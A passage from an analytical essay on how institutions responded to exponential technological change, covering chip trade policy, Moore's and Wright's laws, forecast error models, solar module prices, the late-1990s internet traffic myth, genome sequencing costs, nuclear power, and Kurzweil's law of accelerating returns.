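Trade policy changed only after a slump. In 1985 the market for memory chips shrank by 60%, and Irwin attributes three-quarters of the fall in American companies' revenues to weak demand and only a quarter to lost market share. The government had turned down the industry's request for action over access to the Japanese market in 1982, but when the industry tried again in June 1985, a large trade deficit had made the Reagan administration more receptive. That month Micron, a small memory maker, also filed a complaint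 against Japanese "dumping" of 64-kilobit memory chips, meaning exports at unfairly low prices. In December the Commerce Department opened its own case, covering 256-kilobit chips and all later generations. By including later generations, the department allowed for further growth in chip capacity, which few other institutions in the table did.

In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop dumping chips anywhere in the world. A secret letter recorded that the American industry expected slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. Japan's trade ministry pressed companies to cut output, and prices rose, so American computer makers paid more for memory. By Irwin's count, Texas Instruments and Micron were by then the only American firms still selling memory chips to others, so most of the gain from higher prices went to Japanese companies. They reportedly made $1.2 billion in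 1988 on one generation of chips.

Baldwin (1994) argues in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the minimum prices hurt American industry more than Japanese industry because they did not account for the learning curve, the fall in a chip's production cost as its maker gains experience. The negotiators had acted within about a year of the complaints, but in his view they assumed that production costs would stay constant.

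In 1987, 14 American companies formed SEMATECH to improve chip manufacturing. Congress authorised $100 million a year for five years, and the National Academies put total federal spending at about $850 million. The members disagreed about its purpose but eventually focused on helping American equipment suppliers, much as the VLSI project had helped Japanese ones. Better equipment reduced Japan's advantage in yield from 50% in 1985 to 9% in 1991, and by 1993 American chip makers had regained the largest share of the world market. Khan gives SEMATECH only part of the credit for the recovery, along with a recession in Japan, new competitors in Korea and Taiwan, and the growth of personal computers.

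In *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and the economist Peter Klenow tried to isolate the consortium's effect. They found that its members reduced their own research spending by about $300 million a year, and they interpreted this as the result of sharing work that several firms would otherwise have duplicated. If so, the members saved three times the federal subsidy and could have paid for SEMATECH themselves. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a review of such evaluations, describes the estimated effect as small and only marginally significant. Neither work offers much evidence that the subsidy led these companies to do more research.

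Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, after a chip shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic and amid growing rivalry with China. The act provided about $52 billion, mostly for building factories in the United States. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, using grants it had awarded but not yet paid out. Both measures concerned where companies made chips and who controlled them. Neither was a delayed reaction to rapid growth in the number of components per chip, since that growth had been slowing for about twenty years by then.

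### Intel and Digital Equipment

Gordon Moore was chief executive of Intel when it left the memory chip market in 1985. No company had a shorter recognition lag, because Moore had been using his own forecast since before he co-founded the firm. Even so, Intel stayed in memory through years of Japanese gains and left only when prices collapsed. It then concentrated on microprocessors, and by 1988 it was heading for annual growth of 51% and sales of more than $2 billion, according to a report that Slomovic quotes. Micron also survived, though it stayed in memory, and its sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988.

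Digital Equipment was slower to change, though it understood the trend well. It had grown by selling minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, and it made its own chips. Its head of engineering, Gordon Bell, had argued in 1972 that cheaper components would create a new, smaller class of computer about once a decade. Digital introduced personal computers in 1982 but continued to depend on larger systems built around its own processors and software. Most buyers of personal computers chose machines with standard parts, and much of the profit went to Intel and Microsoft. Digital's founder, Ken Olsen, left in 1992, and Compaq, a personal computer maker, bought the company in 1998.

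Digital Equipment Corporation's chips had kept up with Moore's law. In 1996 Schaller listed the company's Alpha processor at almost 10 million transistors, compared with just over 3 million for Intel's Pentium. But the company failed to change how it made money as computing became cheaper, and a more accurate forecast of chip density would not have solved that problem.

### What prompted the responses

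The history of the chip provides little support for the claim that institutions notice exponential growth late and then change fast. BEA recognised the trend late, but took another ten years to adjust chip prices in its statistics. Congress recognised the privacy problem early and acted slowly. The trade agreement came about a year after the complaints of 1985, but nine years after American firms organised to demand help. In most cases, a war, a scandal or a foreign competitor explains the timing of the response better than the number of doublings since 1965 does.

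Exponential growth contributed to many of these events. Japanese firms overtook American ones by moving quickly to each new generation of memory chips, and computers could not have threatened privacy on a large scale if they had remained rare and expensive. But a forecaster who wants to date the response has to predict when a competitor will take the market or when a scandal will persuade legislators to act. Knowing the growth rate is not enough for that, even if it lets the forecaster predict how powerful chips will be in ten years.

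There is also a good case that governments responded early. Federal agencies bought the first integrated circuits when the largest private customer would not, Congress held hearings on computers and privacy in 1966, and Japan's ministry funded manufacturing methods that the country's companies would need years later. The case is strongest where officials could use the technology themselves. NASA and the Air Force could specify what they wanted, pay a high price for it and test the result. Legislators who worried about privacy lacked that direct control and needed a majority to change anything.

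## Projecting a trend and stating its margin of error

A growth rate does not show when an institution will act, but anyone who plans around a technology still needs an estimate of its future cost, with a margin of error. An agency that expects a price to halve in ten years may plan differently if there is also a one-in-ten chance that the price will rise.

### Extending a trend by time or by production

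Forecasters usually extend a cost trend in one of two ways. A generalised version of Moore's law assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt)

Here p is the cost of one unit, t is the number of years, and μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost, which is negative when the technology improves. If μ is −0.10, cost falls by 9.5% a year.

Wright's law, also called the experience curve, uses production instead of time. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacturing. It relates cost to Z, the total number of units ever made:

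p = c · Z^ω

The constant c is the cost of the first unit, and ω is negative when cost falls with experience. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^ω. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated ω at −0.38 for solar panels. Since 2^(−0.38) is about 0.77, the price of panels fell by about 23% each time cumulative production doubled.

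The two rules give the same forecast when production grows exponentially. If the logarithm of Z rises by a constant r each year, the logarithm of cost changes by ωr each year under Wright's law, which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. The table compares the yearly fall in cost implied by ωr with the fall that Lafond and colleagues measured directly, with their estimates converted to percentages.

| Technology | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Fall in cost per doubling | Yearly fall implied by Wright's law | Yearly fall measured |
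|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 89% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar modules | 37% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| PVC plastic | 15% | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

The match is poorest for wind turbines, whose production grew very unevenly. Cumulative production usually grows much more smoothly than yearly production, because one good or bad year changes the total only a little. Under an approximation derived by Lafond and colleagues, if production grows by about 10% a year, its growth rate fluctuates more than four times as much as that of cumulative production. When experience rises smoothly and exponentially, its effect is hard to distinguish from that of time, so past data rarely show which rule is right.

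Tests of forecasting accuracy have not settled the question either. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best, although Moore's law came close. Lafond and colleagues then compared the two laws on 51 technologies. They supplied Wright's law with the true figures for later production, a large advantage that no real forecaster would have, but its errors were still only slightly smaller than those of Moore's law. When one law predicted too fast a fall in cost, the other usually did too.

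### Why the choice matters for subsidies

A government deciding whether to subsidise production needs to know whether production itself lowers costs. Suppose a subsidy leads manufacturers to complete one extra doubling of cumulative solar module production in the next five years. If Wright's law describes cause and effect, modules will by then be 23% cheaper than they would have been without the subsidy. If costs fall only with time, the subsidy doesn't affect the price, and the government could save money by waiting for modules to get cheaper.

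Lafond and colleagues say the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal relationship is not. Production may grow because costs fall, since lower prices lead people to buy more. Research spending, larger factories and cheaper materials can also cut costs while production happens to be growing. Lafond and colleagues cite work on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially, which is hard to explain if experience is the main cause.

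*Empirically grounded technology forecasts* (Way et al., 2022) estimated that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to use fossil fuels, even before counting avoided climate damage. The case for moving quickly is weaker if clean technologies would become cheaper just as fast anyway.

A practical drawback of Wright's law is that forecasting a cost for a particular date also requires a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, projects a fall from about $3,800 per kilogram to $300 by 2040. It assumes that the mass sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average from 2010 to 2025, so an error in that growth rate would carry over into the price forecast.

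### How errors accumulate

Costs will not exactly follow any rule a forecaster uses. The traditional method is to draw the straight line that best fits the logarithms of past costs and to treat each year's distance from the line as independent of other years' distances. If a shortage pushes the price 30% above the line this year, the forecast for next year is still on the line.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

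y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, the drift μ is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks accumulate in this model, so after the shortage the forecaster expects the usual percentage fall to resume from the higher price rather than from the old trend line.

To forecast the cost τ years ahead, the forecaster starts from the latest value and adds τ times the estimated drift. The error has two sources. Each future year adds a new shock, so the variance from shocks is K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m past yearly changes, which gives the estimate a variance of K²/m. An error in the drift grows in proportion to the number of years ahead, so its variance grows with the square of τ. The total is:

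Variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

If the drift is estimated from 20 yearly changes, then for a forecast 10 years ahead the shocks contribute 10 to the bracket and uncertainty about the drift contributes 5. At 20 years ahead, each contributes 20. Beyond that, most of the variance comes from not knowing the true rate of improvement.

The estimated drift depends only on the first and last costs in the record, because the yearly changes between them add up to the total change. A forecaster who starts the record in an unusually expensive year will therefore predict faster progress, no matter how many ordinary years follow.

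Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. Their fitted line gives a K of about 0.10 at a drift of −0.10, and about 0.40 at a drift of −0.50. They knew of no reason to expect this, and suggested that investors might be trading higher risk for higher returns.

### Testing forecasts on the past

A line can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, because the person drawing it has already seen how the series ends. Margins of error calculated from the distances between the data and a fitted line also tend to be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond avoided both problems by forecasting from a past date, using only the data available then, and comparing their forecast with what happened.

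They did this for 53 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, televisions and wind turbines. Each forecast used six years of costs, which gives five yearly changes, and looked up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this from every possible starting year, producing 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated noise so that they could pool volatile technologies with stable ones.

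Errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simple random walk implied. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next, and added a parameter, θ, to account for them. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well at all horizons, but they had chosen that value to fit the errors, and averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave only about 0.25.

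The choice of technologies may also make the method look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to remove without that full record. Many of the remaining series describe chemicals and end around 1972, because they come from a single book published that year. There was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, but few series were long enough to test this.

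### The forecast for solar modules

Solar modules have one of the longest records of falling prices. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. The price halved about 11 times, or once every five years on average.

Farmer and Lafond estimated a μ of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from the 33 yearly changes up to 2013. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the expected change in the logarithm of the price is 17 × −0.10 = −1.7. The median forecast is therefore $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 a watt.

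The simple formula gives a variance of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.76. For the 2030 price to be no lower than the 2013 price, the forecast would have to be off by 1.7, or 2.2 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1%. With θ at 0.63, the standard deviation rises to 1.03 and the probability to 5%, which is the figure Farmer and Lafond published. With θ at 0.25, the probability would be about 3%. A rise in price is unlikely in all three cases, but its exact probability depends heavily on θ, which is hard to estimate.

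They also considered a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and whose cost would stay level on average. The median cost forecasts cross in about 2024. Under the model, however, solar has only an even chance of being cheaper at that point, so an investor who treated 2024 as a firm date would have been taking a large risk.

By 2026 there were 13 years of results to compare with the forecast. pv magazine's *Global module prices stable-to-soft amid mixed sentiments* (2025) put the price of modules exported from China at about $0.084 a watt in February 2025. Its *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026) put the benchmark price at $0.109 in late July 2026. The table compares these prices with forecasts calculated with Farmer and Lafond's parameters, assuming that general prices rose by about 35% between 2013 and 2025 and 40%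 between 2013 and 2026.

| Year | Median forecast, 2013 dollars per watt | 95% range | Chinese export price, 2013 dollars per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.25 | 0.05 to 1.23 | about 0.06 |
| 2026 | 0.22 | 0.04 to 1.21 | about 0.08 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 1.13 | – |

Both prices fall inside the range but far below the median. Under the model, there was about a 5% chance of a price as low as early 2025's, and about an 11% chance of one as low as July 2026's. Modules would have to become more than ten times as expensive within four years for the 2030 price to match the 2013 price. Farmer and Lafond were right to call this unlikely, though a single outcome cannot show whether 5% was the correct probability.

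Part of the gap may not reflect cheaper production. *The factors shaping Chinese module prices* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers sold modules below cost in 2024 and 2025, at $0.07 to $0.09 a watt. The price then rose by more than 30% between mid-December 2025 and late January 2026. *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (pv magazine, 2026) links the rise to the removal of an export tax rebate and to more expensive solar cells. A random-walk forecast made in early 2025 would have started from the below-cost price as if it were permanent.

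The result also depends on where the buyer is. According to S&P Global (2026), modules delivered in the United States, with duty paid, cost about $0.34 a watt in the first half of 2026, roughly three times the price in China or Europe. That is about $0.24 in 2013 dollars, slightly above the median forecast. Farmer and Lafond's historical series used an average selling price, so neither the Chinese nor the American figure matches it exactly.

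### Expert forecasts compared with models

Officials often ask experts for a forecast instead of using a formula. Experts may know about a new factory or a coming change in the law that has not yet affected prices. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested how much this knowledge helped. They took past expert forecasts for six energy technologies, produced other forecasts with versions of Wright's and Moore's laws, and compared both sets with actual costs in 2019.

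The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' median forecasts were generally closer to it. But for five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both experts and models were too high. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, caused by widespread policies and by social and market forces.

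That explanation limits how far the result applies elsewhere, because if the same policies lowered the cost of several technologies at once, the five forecast failures were not independent. In CMCC's summary of the work, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers warn that the comparison covers few technologies and at most ten years, and does not show that models are better in most cases. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts, which covered many more industries, tended to overestimate progress slightly. It would therefore be a mistake to adjust every technology forecast towards faster progress because of solar power's record.

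The more general lesson is probably that experts are overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often. In a 2015 survey on wind power, for example, experts gave a low-cost estimate that they thought had only a 10% chance of being too high. By 2019–20, costs were below even that estimate, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*. With each doubling of experience, costs had recently been falling two to four times as fast as in the longer record.

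### Forecasting from a short record

With only a few years of data, the margin of error widens for two reasons. The drift is less certain, which makes the τ²/m term larger, and the forecaster has little evidence about K, the size of the yearly shocks. When K is an estimate, the expected squared error relative to that estimate rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). That factor is 1.07 with 33 yearly changes and 2 with five. With three, the factor is infinite, although a forecaster can still calculate a 95% range.

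The table shows the size of that range for a technology with an estimated K of 0.15, the figure for solar modules. A margin of 3 means the range runs from a third of the median forecast to three times the median.

| Yearly changes in the record | Margin 5 years ahead | Margin 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 70 |

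A ten-year forecast based on three yearly changes is therefore almost worthless, even if the four yearly costs used to calculate them lie close to a straight line. These figures don't include the carry-over between shocks that Farmer and Lafond found, which would widen the margins further.

Measuring more often improves the estimate of K but hardly improves the estimate of the drift. Three years of monthly data contain 36 changes, enough to estimate K fairly well if the monthly shocks are independent. This would reduce the margin ten years ahead from 70 to about 7. The drift estimate, however, still depends on the total change over the three years. The same limit applies to AI trends that include many models but cover only a few years.

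Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept falling as they increased the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, so discarding older data generally made forecasts worse. But the formula assumes that the drift stays the same, and even a long record does not guarantee this. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) shows that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls. A forecaster who projected the trend in 1970 from 68 years of data would have stated a narrow margin of error and wrongly predicted that costs would keep falling.

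When the record is too short for any formula, experts may still be able to help. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which they rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, instead of predicting its cost. Researchers then project a range of costs from the rates at which similar technologies became cheaper. In tests on solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses the sun's heat, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. The method depends on finding comparable technologies with longer records, and the choice of comparison can change the forecast as much as the data do.

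## Checking the choice of cases: internet traffic, gene sequencing and nuclear power

People who argue from history about exponential growth usually choose examples of technologies whose growth lasted. The computer chip is famous because it kept improving for decades. Few people write histories of technologies that improved quickly for five years and then stalled.

Suppose 100 technologies double in performance every year for five years, and 20 of them continue for another 25 years. A writer who later looks up the best-known cases will find mostly those 20 and may conclude that fast early growth tends to continue. But a technology picked at random from the 100 in year five would have had only a one-in-five chance of continuing. Farmer and Lafond faced a version of this problem when they left out technologies that had not clearly improved.

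Examples of how institutions responded can be selected in the same way. An agency that adjusts its rules in time gives historians little to write about. One that prepares for growth that never comes looks wasteful rather than late, so it seldom appears in lists of slow responses. The common claim uses only one of the four combinations in the table.

| | Institutions expected rapid improvement | Institutions did not expect it |
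|---|---|---|
| It came | Funders of gene sequencing from 2004 | US statisticians and computer prices before 1985 |
| It was much slower or never came | Internet traffic in the late 1990s; nuclear power | Seldom recorded, because nothing surprising happened |

### Internet traffic in the late 1990s

The U.S. Department of Commerce's April 1998 report *The Emerging Digital Economy* lists among the signs of the internet's rapid growth that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". An endnote cites a 1997 white paper by Inktomi, which sold software for storing copies of web pages closer to their readers. Inktomi had taken the figure from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom and one of the largest operators of the internet's long-distance links. Inktomi and UUNET both stood to gain if customers believed that traffic was growing extremely fast. UUNET could also measure traffic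 only on its own network, which might grow faster than the whole internet if UUNET won customers from rivals.

People dropped the figure's qualifications as they repeated it. The department does describe it as UUNET's estimate six pages after the introduction, but the Associated Press story about the report attributed it to "the government". A later attempt at correction misidentified the source. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), a blog post about the damage the statistic had done, traced it to a telephone interview with the market research firm JD Power, but the endnote that mentions this interview is about car sales.

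Six months after the department's report, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, estimated that traffic was growing by about 100% a year. Doubling every 100 days means 3.65 doublings a year, which would multiply traffic by about 12.6 (2^3.65). The table compares Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates for American long-distance internet links, including their later updates, with what the official figure would have implied from the end of 1996.

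| December | Estimated traffic, terabytes a month | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The statistic had once been roughly true. Traffic rose about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, doubling every 110 days. By early 1997 it was again doubling once a year, as it had in the early 1990s, so the Commerce Department published the statistic more than a year after the spurt had ended.

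Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation paid for the main American network and measured its traffic. Commercial operators then took over, and most kept their figures private, so good data became scarce. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko admits that his evidence was often circumstantial and that he uses "doubling" for annual growth of anywhere from 70% to 150%. His best direct measurements came from a Swiss academic network, whose traffic from the United States grew by 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001. When the network tripled the capacity of its congested American link in late 1998, growth sped up only briefly.

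Public information was enough to show that the popular figure was impossible over a longer period. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17 million times. Even with 500 million users, a generous estimate, that would have meant about 1.5 million bits per second for each user, day and night. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and they typically connected for less than an hour a day.

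People kept repeating the claim anyway. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that in 1999 data traffic was doubling every 90 days. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and cited this as proof that the supply of optical fibre could not meet demand. According to Techdirt's *The Internet Was Never Growing So Fast* (2002), the Wall Street Journal was still explaining to its readers that the claim was a myth in September 2002, almost four years after Coffman and Odlyzko's first paper. Traffic doubled about four times in that period.

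### The overbuilding of fibre

Companies spent $35 billion in two years on new networks, but by mid-2001 only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. That percentage overstates the waste, because companies lay spare strands while a trench is open to avoid digging again. Companies had still built far too much long-distance capacity, even though many homes and businesses lacked fast local connections. The Los Angeles Times (2002) expected the glut on the most heavily built routes, such as those between the United States and Europe, to last five years or more. Odlyzko put the cost of unnecessary networks at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere, an estimate that TaoSecurity quotes from the Economist.

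Odlyzko noted in a talk on the crash that the length of fibre in American long-distance networks grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Traffic that doubled every year would have grown 16-fold in that time, so the extra fibre alone cannot explain the glut. New equipment at the ends of each strand also let it carry many more signals at once. Investors who believed that demand was growing exponentially had paid too little attention to how quickly the capacity of each fibre was growing.

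The traffic myth was only one cause of the crash. Odlyzko was sure that it had helped inflate the shares of optical equipment makers, but he said only that it "may have" contributed to the wider technology bubble. Equipment suppliers collapsed, while total revenue from telephone and data services kept rising and mobile services boomed. *Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008) identifies the closest historical parallel as Britain's railway boom of 1845–48, more than a century before Moore's law.

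A Commerce Department report had given the statistic official authority. *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (2010) argues that the authorities who might act against a bubble have often been among its most gullible supporters. In this case, officials accepted an exponential trend on weak evidence and kept believing in it after it had slowed, which is the opposite of recognizing a trend too late.

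Some planners in the same years underestimated growth instead. Traditional telephone traffic grew by about 10% a year, and operators still sold capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts. A customer whose traffic doubled every year would need eight times as much capacity after three years, and much of a 25-year contract would therefore be nearly worthless. A planner who assumed 10% growth would have built far too little for the internet, and one who assumed a doubling every 100 days would have built far too much. Both rates are exponential, so knowing that growth was exponential helped neither planner.

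### The cost of reading a genome

Gene sequencing better supports the view that institutions underestimate technology, because for a few years its cost fell much faster than the cost of computing. The National Human Genome Research Institute, a US government agency, has tracked what its main laboratories spend to sequence a human-sized genome. The halving times in the table follow from the institute's figures.

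| Period | Cost per genome | Average time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 33 months |

In the first period, laboratories improved and automated a method from the 1970s that reads relatively few pieces of DNA at a time. Costs fell at roughly the pace of Moore's law. The laboratories then switched to machines that read millions of short fragments at once, and computers assembled the results. The institute began using costs from the new machines in January 2008, a few years after the first of them went on sale, so its data make the change look more sudden than it was.

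By late 2011 the largest gains from the switch were over. Costs then barely moved for long stretches, but dropped sharply in 2015, when laboratories adopted a new generation of very large machines. The manufacturer Illumina dominated the market for most of this period and had little need to cut prices quickly. In 2022 Illumina advertised a cost of about $200 per genome, and a new rival, Ultima Genomics, advertised about $100. These prices cover less than the institute's figures, which include labour, equipment and overheads. The institute's figures still leave out most of the work of interpreting a genome, so the cost of a useful medical result fell more slowly than they did.

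A forecast that extended the 2007–2011 trend would have put the cost at about a hundredth of a cent by May 2022. Over the full record, the cost halved every 14 months on average, which is not close to the pace in any of the three periods.

The institute began funding research on far cheaper sequencing methods in 2004, more than three years before the steep fall in cost. It aimed for a $100,000 genome in about five years and a $1,000 genome in about ten. In its own data series, the cost fell below $100,000 in the autumn of 2009, almost exactly on schedule, but was still slightly above $1,000 in late 2015. The institute could set a target, pay several teams to try different methods and measure the results, much as NASA and the Air Force had done with the first integrated circuits.

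Legislators and regulators moved more slowly. Members of Congress introduced bills against genetic discrimination in the mid-1990s, but Congress did not ban it in health insurance and employment until May 2008. As with the Privacy Act, the law came long after the problem was recognised. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first sequencing machine of the new kind for clinical use in November 2013, by which time the cost of sequencing had fallen more than a thousandfold since October 2007. That delay is hard to blame on the agency alone, because a manufacturer has to apply first. The FDA also tried to extend its device rules to tests that laboratories develop for their own use, including many sequencing tests. It issued a final rule in 2024, but a federal court struck it down in March 2025. The main obstacle to that rule was a dispute over the agency's legal powers, which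 a cost forecast could not have settled.

### The rising cost of nuclear power

Nuclear and solar power both came into practical use in the late 1950s. Solar modules then became far cheaper. The cost of electricity from American nuclear plants varied widely but generally doubled or tripled, according to Farmer and Lafond, who used data collected by the energy analyst Mark Cooper. For several decades, experts also underestimated future American nuclear costs by roughly a factor of three.

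An error of that size can reverse a decision and be costly, even if the technology changes slowly. A utility that expects nuclear electricity to cost 4 cents per kilowatt-hour would choose it over a rival source at 8 cents. If the nuclear plant then produces electricity at 12 cents, the rival would have been a third cheaper.

Farmer and Lafond use the nuclear record to warn that shared information, herding or a vested interest can bias expert opinion. A forecaster who relied only on past costs would probably have done better than the experts once several plants had opened, but not at the start, when there were no past costs to extrapolate from. The nuclear forecasters were slow to see that the improvement they expected wasn't happening, which differs from the claim that institutions are slow to see exponential improvement when it occurs. This delay can't be measured as a lag in doublings,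 because costs were not halving.

Coal is a less dramatic case and probably more typical of fuels. Over 150 years its inflation-adjusted price varied by about a factor of three, with no long-term trend. Farmer and Lafond found that it cost about as much as it had in 1890. A list of energy technologies that includes solar modules but leaves out nuclear power and coal will make rapid improvement look normal.

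### Kurzweil's argument and its critics

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technological progress as a whole can stay exponential even when rapid growth in one technology, such as sequencing, slows down. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that each builds on those before it and that a new one takes over as the old one levels off. He describes the result as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, that together follow an exponential path. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

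If each new technology's limit is R times as high as the previous one's, and a new technology arrives every D years, then over a long period performance doubles every D × ln 2 / ln R years. If each limit is ten times as high and a replacement arrives every ten years, the doubling time is about three years. If replacements start taking twenty years, it becomes about six. Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on whether a good enough successor arrives on time, rather than on how long one technology keeps improving. In sequencing, the new machines of the 2000s were such a successor, but nothing comparable followed in the next decade. In chips, the substitutes for Dennard scaling sped up only some kinds of computing.

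Kurzweil also extends his law far beyond machines. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he traces it from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through life and brains, to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. The selection problem is severe here, because the person who draws the curve also decides which events count as milestones. The historian Henry Adams made a similar extrapolation in the early 1900s. He derived a "law of acceleration" from the doubling of coal output and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

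Kurzweil's most persistent critic is Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis argues that anything subject to competition eventually reaches a limit, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one very large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when the curve will level off. Early data cannot show when that will happen, because an S-curve and an exponential start out almost alike.

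Modis's method has also failed. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92% and still rising. Modis had called his figure notional rather than scientific, but the miss is awkward for him because a percentage of the population cannot exceed 100% and so should suit an S-curve well.

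Economists raise a different objection, that progress takes more and more effort to sustain. Across the American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years, according to the study by Bloom and colleagues that also covers chips. Slow innovation in one industry can also hold back others that depend on it. Fisher and Severini use this idea to distinguish three possible futures. Progress accelerates if innovations outpace new bottlenecks, stays roughly steady if the two keep pace, and stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster. Kurzweil's law requires progress to keep accelerating, and falling research productivity is evidence against assuming that it will.

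Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest less on technical facts than on differing views of how technology has changed and will change. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Each position has a more certain and a more cautious version. The two groups disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast, and whether technological growth will speed up, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini think none of these questions can be settled by scientific proof.

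Polls of experts have the same problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of AI researchers instead of Kurzweil's curves. In the more recent of the surveys that Fisher and Severini examine, 31% of those invited responded, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who think advanced AI is an important subject were probably more likely to attend these conferences and to answer.

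Fisher and Severini's conclusion fits arguments about centuries better than arguments about the next few years. They reached it by interpreting published writings, without testing whether new data change anyone's mind. The dispute over internet traffic was also about the path of a technology, but measurements could have settled it by 1998. Fisher and Severini make a stronger point about competition, that people who think a technology is inevitable will race to build it and so help bring it about. The fibre boom shows a limit to this effect, because belief in rapid growth led companies to lay a great deal of fibre but could not make people send enough data to fill it.

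### Drawing up a fair set of cases

A fairer test would choose its cases before anyone looked at how they ended:

1. Write an entry rule that uses only information available at the time. One example is every technology in an existing database whose cost fell by at least 10% a year for five years. Keep the ones that later stalled. To learn how often forecasts of improvement fail, draw a second set from forecasts made at the time, because a rule based on falling costs would leave out nuclear power.
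2. Fix the measure and the dates in advance. Internet traffic, network capacity and one company's traffic grew at different rates, and sequencing costs give a different halving time for almost any pair of years.
3. Trace each growth rate to whoever measured it, and work out what it would imply if it continued. A figure that requires every modem user to receive video day and night is wrong or out of date.
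4. Record what each institution expected and when it acted, including early responses, false alarms and decisions to do nothing.
5. Count related cases together, such as technologies that became cheaper because of the same policy or because they all relied on cheaper chips.
6. Report the share of cases that fit the claim, with a margin of error. Even if ten randomly chosen, independent cases all fit, the true share of exceptions could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

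## Measuring late recognition: solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries on energy, publishes its *World Energy Outlook* every autumn. The report has projected energy supply and demand since 1993 and the growth of solar power since 2002, so anyone can compare each edition's projections with what happened.

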